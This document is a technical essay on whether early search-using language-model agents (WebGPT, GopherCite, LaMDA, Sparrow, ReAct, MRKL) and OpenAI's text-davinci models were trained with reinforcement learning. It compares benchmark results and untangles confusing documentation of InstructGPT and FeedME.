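The reward model favors best-of-64 far more than people do. When the best of 64 answers is compared with one new answer, each of the 65 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the best of the 64 outscores the new one 64 times out of 65, or 98.5% of the time. Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n + 1) is the maximum for any model. People preferred the best-of-64 answer 68% of the time. Some of the difference comes from disagreement among the judges, which would lower the figure even for a perfect reward model. The rest comes from the reward model's error,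 which best-of-n selects for along with quality.

### How later papers describe WebGPT

The ReAct paper's description of WebGPT as using RL fits the project but not the evaluated models. It appears in a passage about a baseline, which Yao and colleagues made by deleting the written reasoning from their worked examples and keeping the actions. They remark that this baseline loosely resembles how WebGPT uses the web, then list the differences. They correctly note that OpenAI trained its model for the task, whereas they prompted theirs. This contrast doesn't depend on RL, because behavior cloning had already changed WebGPT's weights.

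ReAct's introduction makes a less noticeable mistake by grouping WebGPT with SayCan among systems that predict actions from what a pretrained model has learned from language. That description fits SayCan, but WebGPT learned to issue browser commands from thousands of demonstrations.

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) use the same shorthand in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, DeepMind's paper on GopherCite, a question-answering system that supports its answers with quotations. They write that WebGPT "uses RLHP" (reinforcement learning from human preferences), but they also cite Nakano and colleagues' finding that RL does worse than supervised fine-tuning once a reward model picks among many answers. Their phrase describes the project, though a reader who sees only the phrase will take it as a description of the model.

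Other sources distinguish best-of-n from reinforcement learning. Beirami and colleagues cite WebGPT as an example of best-of-n, and OpenAI's blog post lists its best-of-64 model and its reinforcement learning model separately. In short, OpenAI fine-tuned WebGPT on human demonstrations and used a reward model to choose among its answers.

### LaMDA, GopherCite and Sparrow

People often mention WebGPT together with three other systems from 2022 that also used a search engine to answer questions. They differ in whether the model that produced the reported results was trained with RL.

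LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, learned to query a search engine, several times if needed, before replying. Menick and colleagues describe it as "fully supervised". Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, likewise report that it used supervised learning and ranking, whereas their own system used RL. Google's raters gave LaMDA's replies absolute scores, while WebGPT's contractors chose between pairs of answers. LaMDA generated several replies and a ranking step picked one, so human ratings still influenced what a user saw. Glaese and colleagues report that two similar dialogue systems, SeeKeR and BlenderBot 3, also used no RL.

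GopherCite is a weaker example of an acting system because an ordinary program sends the user's question to Google and the model only reads the results. The model then writes a claim and supports it with a word-for-word quotation. DeepMind fine-tuned its 280-billion-weight Gopher model on answers that raters had approved and trained a reward model on about 33,000 rated pairs. It then used A2C, an older relative of PPO, to run RL from the fine-tuned model. DeepMind measured the share of answers that raters judged both plausible and supported by the quotation.

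| Model and selection | Short factual questions | ELI5 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| RL, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| RL, best of 64 | 74.8% | not reported |
| RL, best of 16 | not reported | 66.9% |

The paper's abstract describes GopherCite as trained with RL from human preferences and gives two headline results, 80% and 67%, but only the model behind the 67% was trained with RL. So "GopherCite", like "WebGPT", refers to more than one model.

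These results partly repeat WebGPT's. RL clearly helped when the model answered once, but on short factual questions the RL model did worse than the model without RL when the answer was selected from 64 samples. Menick and colleagues suspect that RL had made the answers less varied, and they note that their RL training leaned toward ELI5 questions. On ELI5, the source of most of WebGPT's questions, the RL model stayed ahead at every number of samples. The test sets had only 115 and 121 questions, and the margins of error are around six or seven points each way, so neither ranking is certain. Together, the results suggest that RL's value after selection depends on the details of the training, and that WebGPT's result does not always hold.

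Sparrow, DeepMind's dialogue agent, is the clear case of RL on the language model. Glaese and colleagues started from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and fine-tuned it on dialogues that raters had liked. They then ran A2C with rewards from a model that predicts which replies people prefer and another that predicts whether a reply breaks one of 23 rules, such as the rule against threatening statements. During this training, Sparrow played both the user and the agent. It also wrote search queries, which were rewarded separately, so RL shaped its searching directly.

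Sparrow's best version also picks among eight candidate replies, four written without a search and four based on search results, so this choice determines whether the user sees evidence. Combining RL with this selection worked best, both for pleasing raters and for resisting attempts to make Sparrow break its rules. Those attempts succeeded in 8% of conversations.

RL changed Sparrow's weights, but only in the top 16 layers of Chinchilla, the model it was built from. DeepMind froze the lower 64 layers to save memory, so most of the network stayed as pretraining had left it. Someone who searches the Sparrow paper for the word "freeze" could therefore mistakenly conclude that RL didn't change the model.

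| System | What issues the searches | RL on the reported model | Selection among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | the model, step by step | no | best of 4, 16 or 64 |
| LaMDA | the model | no | yes, by a ranking step |
| GopherCite, factual questions | a program that forwards the question | no | best of 64 |
| GopherCite, ELI5 | a program that forwards the question | yes | best of 16 |
| Sparrow | the model | yes | best of 8 |

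### The four claims

The task-level claim is true of the three models that OpenAI evaluated as WebGPT. OpenAI trained them for the task by behavior cloning, so shortening "no RL" to "no training" would make the claim false. The task-level claim is false for the RL models from the same project, which makes the history-level and system-level claims false for them too.

The claim about training history also holds for the three evaluated models. OpenAI started from GPT-3 with no training beyond pretraining, then updated its weights only through supervised learning.

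Leaving Bing aside, the system-level claim is also true, though RL may have had a slight indirect influence on the reward model. OpenAI collected the answers for its comparisons from models trained with "various combinations of methods", and some of those models were probably trained with RL. If so, RL helped produce some of the answers that people judged, but it was not used to train the reward model.

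The selection-level claim is false in two ways. OpenAI used the reward model's scores first to help decide how long to train the behavior cloning (BC) model, and then to choose which answer to give a user.

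## What a prompt leaves unchanged: ReAct and MRKL

OpenAI used about 6,000 demonstrations to get GPT-3 to operate a browser. Yao and colleagues got PaLM to look things up on Wikipedia with six demonstrations in a prompt, without changing its weights. AI21 Labs did train part of MRKL, although people often describe it as another system that relies on prompting alone.

### How a frozen model comes to act

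Yao and colleagues describe ReAct in RL terms, although they don't use RL. At step t, the agent's context c_t is everything it has observed and done so far. A policy π(a_t | c_t) gives the probability of each possible action a_t in that context. Behavior cloning and RL change the policy by updating the model's weights, while ReAct changes it by adding worked examples to the context.

ReAct also adds something to the set of actions. If A is the set of actions that the environment accepts, the ReAct agent chooses from A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of language. Yao and colleagues call an item from L a thought. A thought has no effect on Wikipedia or the game, and the program returns no observation for it. It only becomes part of the context for later steps:

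c_{t+1} = (c_t, thought)

Because L is unlimited, learning from scratch which thoughts are useful would be very hard, so the method depends on a model that has already learned a great deal about language.

One of the six examples for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia pages, asks which documentary is about Finnish rock groups, *Adam Clayton Powell* or *The Saimaa Gesture*. The human-written solution goes roughly like this:

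1. Action: search for "Adam Clayton Powell". Observation: no page has that exact title, but a list of similar titles includes "Adam Clayton Powell (film)".
2. Action: search for the film. Observation: it is a 1989 American documentary about a politician.
3. Thought: this film isn't about Finnish rock groups, so the answer must be the other one.
4. Action: finish with "The Saimaa Gesture".

The example shows the model the format of an action, how to recover from a failed search, and how to answer by elimination without looking up the second film. WebGPT's demonstrations also contained these kinds of skills, but a prompt has no lasting effect on the model. The next question starts from the same six examples, so a search that wasted three moves doesn't make the same mistake less likely.

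Besides the six examples for HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues used three for FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia) and one for WebShop. For the household game ALFWorld, they wrote three examples for each of six types of task and used two at a time, so the four benchmarks needed about 28 in total. They chose the tasks at random from the training sets, and the annotators simply typed their thoughts alongside their actions. In the question-answering tasks, a thought precedes every action. In the longer games, the model determines when to write one.

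### ALFWorld: prompting against imitation

ALFWorld is a text-based game set in a simulated house. A typical task is to examine a piece of paper under a desk lamp, which means finding both objects in a house that can have 50 or more locations. Yao and colleagues tested on 134 games that were not in the training set.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ReAct, best of six prompts | 71% |
| ReAct, average of six prompts | 57% |
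| PaLM with actions but no thoughts, best of six prompts | 45% |
| BUTLER, best of eight runs | 37% |

BUTLER is an imitation learner, trained on 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task, so the comparison with it does not involve RL. This is easy to miss in the abstract of the ReAct paper, which reports that ReAct beat "imitation and reinforcement learning methods" by 34 and 10 percentage points on the two benchmarks. The 34 points are the lead over BUTLER.

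The 71% figure also overstates ReAct's performance a little, because it comes from the best of six prompts, chosen by their scores on the test games themselves. The six prompts used different pairs of the three written examples in different orders. Someone who wrote a single prompt should expect a score closer to the average of 57%. Still, the worst of the six reached 48%, which beats the best result of either rival.

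BUTLER may have been a weak baseline. In a footnote, Yao and colleagues mention that other researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2, a much smaller language model than PaLM, on 3,553 tasks and done much better than BUTLER. Yao and colleagues left that model out of their comparison because it had been trained on all six types of task together. The results therefore show that a prompted PaLM can beat one trained agent by a wide margin, but not that prompting beats imitation learning in general.

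Yao and colleagues also tested what the thoughts contribute by rewriting them in the same examples so that they only broke down the goal and named the current subgoal. The new thoughts no longer covered when a subgoal was complete, what should come next or where a household object was likely to be. The average success rate fell from 57% to 48%, and the best from 71% to 53%. The actions in the examples were the same in both versions, so the difference came from the thoughts that people had written around them.

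Because the thoughts are ordinary text, a person can also edit them during a task to change the agent's behavior. In one failed game, Yao and colleagues deleted a false statement from one thought and added hints to a later one, and the model then completed the task. They point out that a person can't correct an RL agent this way, since its policy is in its weights.

### WebShop: the comparison that involves RL

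WebShop tests agents on 500 shopping instructions, such as a request for a nightstand with drawers, a nickel finish and a price under $140. The score is the average percentage of requested attributes that the purchased product has, and the success rate is the percentage of instructions for which the product meets every requirement.

| Agent | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 59.9 | 29.1% |
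| Imitation, then RL | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| PaLM with actions but no thoughts | 62.3 | 30.1% |
| ReAct | 66.6 | 40.0% |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% |

RL raised the average score by 2.5 points but did not raise the success rate. The success rate fell by 0.4 points, or about two instructions out of 500, so the two trained agents did about equally well on that measure. The higher score makes sense because the RL reward depended on how closely the product matched the instruction. The agent seems to have learned to buy products somewhat closer to the request, without getting more of them completely right.

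With one example and no written thoughts, PaLM matched both trained agents, so nearly all of ReAct's lead over them came from the thoughts. Yao and colleagues found that the thoughts helped the model connect a noisy product page to the request, such as by noting that an ottoman's listed size and color fit what the shopper wanted. Human experts still did far better, looking at many more products and rewording their searches more often.

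The figures for the trained agents come from the earlier WebShop paper, so the table can't show what RL would have added to PaLM.

### HotpotQA: where acting did not help

On HotpotQA, PaLM answered 27.4% of the questions correctly with ReAct prompting, counting only exact matches with the reference answer. It reached 29.4% with *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which the examples contain reasoning but no actions. It scored 28.7% when the examples contained only questions and answers, and did worst (25.7%) with actions alone, so access to Wikipedia did not help on its own.

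To find out why, Yao and colleagues read 200 transcripts, half from ReAct and half from chain-of-thought prompting, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, compared with 16% for chain-of-thought. Often the model got stuck repeating the same thought and action. In another 23% of ReAct's failures, the search returned nothing useful and the model didn't recover.

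Yao and colleagues suspect that the loops came from always choosing the most likely next token. That is plausible because a transcript that already contains a search makes the same search a likely continuation, and nothing in PaLM's training had penalized wasted moves on Wikipedia. RL on the task could have penalized them, at least indirectly, by rewarding only attempts that ended in a correct answer.

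Looking things up was more useful on FEVER, where a claim may be false because of one small detail. ReAct judged 60.9% of claims correctly, compared with 56.3% for chain-of-thought. The best prompting results on both benchmarks came from combining the two methods. One version switched to chain-of-thought if ReAct had no answer after a fixed number of steps, then took the most common answer among 21 samples, and it reached 35.1% on HotpotQA. Specialized systems trained on the two tasks did much better, with 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on FEVER.

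Prompting also needed a very large model. With versions of PaLM that had 8 or 62 billion weights, ReAct was the worst of the four prompting methods on HotpotQA. Fine-tuning those models on ReAct transcripts made it the best of the four. The same prompts also worked with OpenAI's text-davinci-002.

### MRKL trained its router

MRKL (Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language, pronounced "miracle") is a design for a whole system. A router sends the user's text to one of several modules, such as a calculator, a currency converter, a company database or a small specialized language model. Text that fits none of them goes to a large general language model. A module's output can go to the user or to another module. AI21's implementation is called Jurassic-X, after its language model Jurassic-1.

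Karpas and colleagues avoided fine-tuning the large model for a practical reason. Tuning it for one task makes it less useful for others. Tuning it on a hundred tasks makes it more versatile, but adding another task then means training on all of them again, because networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones. MRKL instead leaves the large model unchanged and trains small parts around it. When AI21 adds a module, only the router needs more training.

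The router is a neural network, and the paper's experiments test one of its jobs, extracting the numbers and the operation from an arithmetic question for the calculator. This gets harder when a problem gives the numbers in words or describes the operation indirectly. AI21 used prompt tuning for this job on a frozen model, J1-large.

A program generated the problems from templates, so it knew the correct extraction for each one. Training adjusted the ten learned vectors to make that extraction more likely. If v stands for the vectors, θ for the model's weights and η for the step size, each update has the form

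v ← v − η × (gradient with respect to v of −ln P(correct extraction | v, problem; θ))

Supervised fine-tuning applies the same kind of update to θ, which stays fixed here. A model of this size typically represents a token with a few thousand numbers, so the training changed tens of thousands of numbers and left the model's 7 billion parameters fixed. The first two experiments ran for 3,000 updates, with 32 problems per update. Every problem came with its correct output, so this is supervised learning and involves no RL.

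In the first experiment, AI21 trained the system on 40 pairs of single-digit numbers and tested it on numbers of up to nine digits. It got every addition right and at least 98% of the multiplications at every length. Without a calculator, GPT-3's accuracy at addition fell to 25.5% with four-digit numbers and 9.3% with five. Since the calculator does the arithmetic in Jurassic-X, any mistake must come from the extraction.

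Karpas and colleagues also tried ordinary prompting, with ten worked examples in place of the learned vectors. The figures below are for addition.

| Test | Prompt tuning | Ten worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-digit numbers, written as digits | 100% | 100% |
| Five-digit numbers, written as words | 99% | 60% |
| Nine-digit numbers, written as words | 98% | 0% |
| A phrasing that was not in the training data ("The sum of x and y is") | 99% | 22% |

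AI21 tested prompting as an alternative and rejected it because it was not reliable enough for a commercial product, so it is wrong to describe MRKL as a prompting method.

The learned vectors were reliable only for the kinds of wording that the training templates had prepared them for. Vectors trained only on problems written with digits gave 15.6% accuracy when the numbers were written as words, although training on words carried over well to digits. Vectors trained on single operations worked for most two-step problems, but accuracy was only 1% when a sum contained a product, as in "what is the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8".

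The experiments cover only part of Jurassic-X. Karpas and colleagues leave how the router chooses among modules for a separate discussion. A DeepLearning.AI article, *Neural Nets + Rules = Truer Text*, describes the router as a trained transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) that picks the modules and rewrites the input to suit them. According to the article, some tasks also use a small trained network that modifies Jurassic-1's internal representation of a question and feeds it back into Jurassic-1, which produces the answer. Both descriptions fit a frozen large model with trained parts around it.

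### The LangChain agent called MRKL

The confusion probably comes largely from LangChain, an open-source library for connecting language models to tools. Its source code describes one module as an "attempt to implement MRKL systems" and links to AI21's paper. But the module has no trained router. It builds a prompt from a list of tools, a description of each and instructions on the format to use, and the language model picks the tool by continuing the text. LangChain calls this type of agent "zero-shot ReAct". *Zero-shot* means that the prompt has instructions but no worked examples, which Yao and colleagues' prompts did include.

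Harrison Chase, who started LangChain, added a demonstration called *MRKL* to its documentation in November 2022 (Chase, 2022). He asks for the age of Olivia Wilde's boyfriend raised to the power of 0.23. The model writes that it needs to find the boyfriend's age and searches for his name, which returns Harry Styles. It then searches for Styles's age, gets 28, and sends 28^0.23 to a calculator, which returns about 2.15. A general-purpose model carries out the whole sequence by following written instructions.

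Another of Chase's examples shows a weakness of this approach. The model has to find a company's number of sales and total revenue in 2013. It queries the database twice, but both queries add up the money, so the final answer gives 450.58 as both the revenue and the number of sales. The transcript follows the format perfectly, but the prompt had not told the model how to check whether a result made sense.

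MRKL can therefore mean AI21's design, which has a trained router, or LangChain's agent, which relies on a prompt alone. LangChain has since deprecated the agent, but tutorials and forum posts from that period still use the name. The claim that "MRKL just prompts the model" is true only of LangChain's version.

### ReAct as the baseline in 2026

In 2022, ReAct was the new method and RL was the baseline. Papers from 2026 present RL as the new method and ReAct as the baseline, often on the same two benchmarks. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares prompting with several forms of RL on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights. The table gives success rates.

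| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 14.8% | 7.8% |
| ReAct prompting | 31.2% | 19.5% |
| RL with GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| RL with G2PO, the paper's own method | 96.9% | 78.3% |

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. With R for an attempt's reward, each attempt gets

advantage = (R − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

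If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. G2PO refines this by crediting individual steps. It pools the attempts that pass through the same state, such as the same web page, to estimate how promising that state is, then rewards actions that lead to a more promising state.

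ReAct prompting more than doubled the success rate of the untrained model, but RL then raised it much further. Part of the gap comes from the model's size, because ReAct also did poorly with the smaller PaLM models. Size doesn't explain all of it, since Wang and colleagues prompted Qwen3.5-397B, a model more than 50 times larger, and it reached 71.9% on ALFWorld and 17.2% on WebShop. That WebShop figure is less than half of what PaLM achieved in 2022, which suggests that the two papers set up the test differently and that percentages from different years are not directly comparable.

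*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.1% on ALFWorld and 82.6% on WebShop for another RL method on the same Qwen model. Its ReAct figures are identical to those of Wang and colleagues, but they are not independent confirmation because Du and colleagues took their baselines from earlier papers.

RL did not help on WebShop in 2022, but it did in *Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-8B by imitation and then with RL. RL raised success on WebShop from 28.0% to 39.5%, while prompting the model to reason before acting, without this training, gave 15.5%. The imitation result is close to the 29.1% of 2022. The lack of improvement from RL in 2022 probably reflects the particular agent and training method, and it is poor evidence that RL can't improve a shopping agent.

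The agents in all three papers write out their reasoning before they act, as ReAct's did. Many people now call any such agent a ReAct agent, even after RL has changed its weights. The name describes the format of the transcript and no longer indicates how the model was trained.

### Verdicts on the four claims

For ReAct with PaLM, the task-level claim is true in the strongest sense, because nobody trained anything for the task. The history-level claim is also true, as it was for SayCan with the same model, but the ReAct paper only hints at this. It suggests that fine-tuning to follow human instructions is why text-davinci-002 did better than PaLM, which implies that PaLM had none. The system-level claim is true if we set aside Wikipedia's search engine, because the rest of the system is ordinary code.

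The selection-level claim also holds for PaLM-based ReAct. No reward model ranked its outputs, and when Yao and colleagues sampled 21 answers, they took a majority vote. The one qualification is that the headline figure of 71% on ALFWorld comes from the best of six prompts, chosen by success on the test games. The 57% average across all six involves no such choice.

The task-level claim is true of AI21's MRKL calculator experiments, but "no training" would be false, because gradient descent produced the ten vectors. The history-level claim appears to be true of J1-large, which Karpas and colleagues describe only as a pretrained model. The system-level claim is true of the calculator experiments and probably true of Jurassic-X as a whole, but AI21's paper doesn't explain how the router learned to choose among modules.

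The selection-level claim also holds for the calculator experiments, because templates produced the training data and no rating filtered the outputs. In three of the five experiments, AI21 kept the version of the vectors that did best on a separate set of problems. This is routine in supervised learning, and the score measured agreement with known answers and involved no learned reward or human preference.

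LangChain's agent passes the task-level test, but its name doesn't show how the model was trained. Chase's code requests an OpenAI model without specifying which one, and OpenAI had trained its models in different ways.

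## How the underlying model had been trained: text-davinci-002 and its relatives

In 2022, developers could choose among OpenAI models with similar names but different training. OpenAI had trained davinci only to predict text, text-davinci-002 partly on answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RL. A developer could build ReAct's loop on any of them with only a prompt, so an acting system with no training of its own could still use a model shaped by human feedback.

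For most of 2022, outsiders had trouble telling which models had been trained with RL, largely because OpenAI used the name InstructGPT for several training methods.

### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues wanted GPT-3 to follow instructions, which is a different skill from continuing a web page. They hired about 40 contractors and took most of their prompts from what customers had entered in the Playground, OpenAI's website for trying out its models. They then trained the model in three steps.

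The first was supervised fine-tuning on responses that the contractors wrote. OpenAI trained on these demonstrations for 16 passes, although the model stopped getting better at predicting unseen demonstrations after the first. Further passes still raised human ratings and the reward model's scores, and the team chose which version of the weights to keep by its reward model score. OpenAI had tuned WebGPT's behavior-cloned model in a similar way.

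In the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. Ranking K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36, which is much faster than showing people one pair at a time. The reward model learned from the rankings by minimizing

loss = average over pairs of −ln σ(score of the preferred response − score of the other)

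where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), the same curve as in WebGPT's reward model. If the preferred response scores a point higher, the loss for that pair is 0.31. If it scores a point lower, the loss is 1.31, so training pushes the scores toward the order that people chose.

The third step was RL with PPO on about 31,000 prompts, with no new human labels. The model reads a prompt x, writes a response y and receives the reward model's score, and that ends the attempt. With P for the model in training and P₀ for the supervised model from the first step, PPO maximizes

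average of [score(x, y) − β × ln(P(y | x) / P₀(y | x))] + γ × average of ln P(pretraining text)

The β term is the KL penalty that OpenAI also used for WebGPT. A response that is ten times as likely as it was under the supervised model loses 2.3 × β points. Ouyang and colleagues added the γ term because RL had made the model worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation from French, and some continued training on predicting ordinary text mostly fixed this. They call the models trained with this term PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" in their paper means these models unless they note otherwise.

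People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and to the supervised model's about 73% of the time. WebGPT's RL version beat its behavior-cloned version only 58% of the time. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but RL clearly did more for InstructGPT. OpenAI says the whole InstructGPT procedure used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining.

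### One name, several training methods

The same paper, which made InstructGPT famous as an RL model, also applies the name to models trained without RL. In a footnote, Ouyang and colleagues explain that the customers' prompts came from people using "earlier versions of the InstructGPT models", which OpenAI had trained on demonstrations alone. Those versions had been available since January 2021.

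OpenAI's announcement of January 27, 2022, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, caused more confusion. OpenAI wrote that InstructGPT models were now the default on its API, the service through which programs use its models, and called RLHF its "core technique" for training InstructGPT. Anyone who read both statements would conclude that the default model had been trained with RL. InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions* (2022), a news report from February, describes it that way.

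A footnote to the announcement pointed to a problem with that conclusion. It described the API versions as updated models trained on the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method", with details to follow in a forthcoming publication. Even a careful reader could hardly have guessed from this that the API models were trained without RL.

OpenAI described how it had trained the models on its API on a page called "Model index for researchers". The company has since removed the page, but archived copies exist, and several papers repeat its descriptions. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 with a method called FeedME, short for "Feedback Made Easy", and text-davinci-003 with PPO. The index also listed FeedME for two smaller models, text-curie-001 and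 text-babbage-001.

FeedME is supervised fine-tuning on two kinds of examples: responses that people wrote, and responses that models wrote and labelers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. The InstructGPT paper describes a seven-point quality scale, and the labelers probably used the same one here. Training then maximizes

sum of ln P(y | x) over the demonstrations and the responses rated 7

The ratings only decide which responses enter the sum, so a response rated 6 is excluded just like one rated 1. In PPO, by contrast, the model keeps writing new responses during training, and each response's score determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. Some researchers would still call FeedME a form of RL because it trains on outputs that people scored highly.

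The table shows how the names relate. Apart from the second row, it follows the descriptions in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*.

| Model | Starting point | Training after pretraining | RL on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 | none | no |
| InstructGPT, in the 2022 paper | GPT-3 | demonstrations, then PPO | yes |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | FeedME | no |
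| code-davinci-002 | a descendant of GPT-3, trained on text and code | none listed | none listed |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME | no |
| text-davinci-003 | an improved text-davinci-002 | PPO | yes |

The number at the end of each model's name is a release number and doesn't indicate a training method. Two of the models have names ending in "-002", but one is a base model (pretraining only) and the other was fine-tuned with FeedME.

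### The mode-collapse post

A 2022 LessWrong post, originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", describes mode collapse and other odd behavior in text-davinci-002. In mode collapse, a model keeps giving much the same output where a base model's answers would vary. The original title attributed the behavior to RLHF.

The researcher then heard from several people they considered credible that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. They removed "due to RLHF" from the title, wrote *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* and apologized for spreading the error. They couldn't remember how they had come to treat the assumption as fact. Over several months they had discussed the model's behavior with dozens of people, some of whom they thought well informed, and nobody had corrected them. They noticed OpenAI's footnote only on the day they wrote the correction.

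The correction seems to have come before the index, though other accounts tend to credit the index with exposing the mistake. Another post linked to the correction on November 23, 2022, and OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on November 28. In a comment under the correction, a reader mentions the index and says OpenAI has "just released" descriptions of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. So the index confirmed what the researcher had already heard privately. A later commenter dates the index to October 2022, which would fit only if OpenAI added text-davinci-003 to an existing page.

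The researcher's observations of text-davinci-002 still stand, since only the explanation was wrong. The researcher points out that models that were trained with RLHF also show mode collapse. Because supervised and RL models can behave alike in this way, it is risky to infer from a model's behavior that RL produced it. Likewise, someone who watches an agent built on text-davinci-002 stubbornly pursue a goal can't tell from that whether RL is responsible.

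People still disagree about whether OpenAI misled them. In *OpenAI lied about SFT vs. RLHF*, a discussion under way by February 2025, the opening post calls the episode a definitive case of lying. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning.) One reply objects that OpenAI never explicitly claimed that text-davinci-002 was the model in the paper, but concedes that the mistake was easy to make and that OpenAI as an organization did little to clear it up. Another reply challenges people to name anyone who read the documentation correctly between the January announcement and the index.

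OpenAI's announcement gave RLHF as the core technique and mentioned the exception only in a vague footnote. The footnote probably keeps the announcement from being outright false, but "slightly different" is a poor description of a method that leaves out the RL step, so readers who believed the main text made a reasonable mistake.

### ReAct on text-davinci-002

Yao and colleagues ran most of their experiments on PaLM, but in an appendix they tried the same prompts on text-davinci-002.

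| Benchmark | PaLM | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 games | 70.9% | 78.4% |
| HotpotQA, 500 questions | 29.4% | 30.8% |

On ALFWorld, text-davinci-002 won 105 games and PaLM 95. Both used the set of examples that had worked best for PaLM, which if anything favored PaLM, so the lead of ten games is probably real. On HotpotQA the gap is seven questions, which could easily be chance. (PaLM's 27.4% in the main results comes from a different set of questions. The 29.4% here is for a random sample of 500.)

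The paper labels this model "GPT-3" and cites the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, but text-davinci-002 came from a later base model and then went through FeedME. A reader who follows the citation will find a model with pretraining only, and wrongly conclude that the model in the second column had the same kind of training history as the one in the first.

Yao and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002 did better than PaLM "possibly because it is finetuned with human instruction following". That wording is right whether or not the fine-tuning was supervised. But the explanation is only a guess, because the two models also differ in their pretraining. A run on code-davinci-002, the base model for text-davinci-002, would have helped to separate the two causes, but they don't report one.

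The history-level claim, that no RL ever changed the model's weights, appears to be true of ReAct on text-davinci-002, based on OpenAI's short description. No source reports RL on code-davinci-002 either. As with PaLM, the task-level claim is true because nobody trained the model for ALFWorld or HotpotQA, and the rest of the system is ordinary code. The selection-level claim is false because people's ratings decided which model-written answers OpenAI trained on, so human preferences directly affected the weights.

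"ReAct used no human feedback" is therefore true of the 70.9% result and false of the 78.4% result, although the prompt and the loop were the same. This also weakens the paper's argument that ReAct is a much cheaper way to get a policy than WebGPT, which Yao and colleagues criticize for relying on "expensive human feedback for reinforcement learning". The argument is fair for PaLM, but with text-davinci-002, ReAct benefited from human feedback that OpenAI had already paid for. ReAct still saved on task-specific data, because that feedback was about following instructions in general, not about searching Wikipedia or finding objects in a simulated house.

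### What OpenAI has not documented

The biggest gap concerns which models wrote the responses that labelers rated 7 out of 7. When a reader of the mode-collapse correction asked Jan Leike, one of the leads of OpenAI's alignment team, he said they came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few from base models, if any.

That doesn't settle how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. They could have learned from demonstrations alone, from an earlier round of FeedME, or from PPO. PPO is possible because Ouyang and colleagues had PPO models at the time and collected some of their human comparisons on those models' outputs. If any of the top-rated responses came from a PPO model, then text-davinci-002 learned to imitate text that RL had shaped. The history-level claim would still be true as worded, because RL would have changed a different model's weights. But text-davinci-002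 would differ less from an RL model in practice than "supervised" suggests.

This possibility also affects the mode-collapse case. One reader suggested that RL might have produced the repetitive behavior in an earlier model, and that FeedME then copied it into text-davinci-002. Supervised fine-tuning on a narrow set of excellent answers may also be enough to cause the repetition. Outsiders can't easily test these explanations on OpenAI's models because they don't know the training data. They would have to train several models on known data with different methods and compare them.

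OpenAI also hasn't published how many model-written responses went into FeedME, what share of the data they made up, or who rated them. According to the index, models trained with the same method might have different data, since OpenAI generally used the best datasets it had at the time. So text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 may differ in their fine-tuning examples as well as in their base models.

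### PaLM and FLAN

Of Google's models, PaLM had only been pretrained when SayCan and ReAct used it. ReAct's prompt added a handful of worked examples written by people, but these were demonstrations, not feedback on the model's outputs. FLAN, the planner in SayCan's first version, had also been fine-tuned with supervision on standard language tasks, such as classification and question answering, each with an instruction attached. People had supplied the tasks and the correct answers. Like text-davinci-002, FLAN learned from examples of instructions and good responses, but FLAN's data, unlike text-davinci-002's, included no human judgments of a model's writing.

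The name FLAN is also ambiguous. Ouyang and colleagues tested a "FLAN" model that they made themselves by fine-tuning the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on about a million examples from the FLAN dataset. They kept the version that scored highest with their reward model, so human preferences influenced its selection, which was not true of Google's FLAN. People preferred InstructGPT to this "FLAN" 78% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues think one reason is that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' API use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

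This result also suggests why the training data matters to an acting system. FLAN and text-davinci-002 were both trained by supervised fine-tuning on instructions, but they learned from different kinds of responses, so a planner built on one may behave quite differently from one built on the other.

### Changing one line of code

Running ReAct's loop on text-davinci-003 makes the history-level claim false, because OpenAI had trained that model with RL. It makes the system-level claim false too, because the model is part of the system. Once OpenAI released text-davinci-003, a developer could easily do this by accident, just by changing the model's name in a program.

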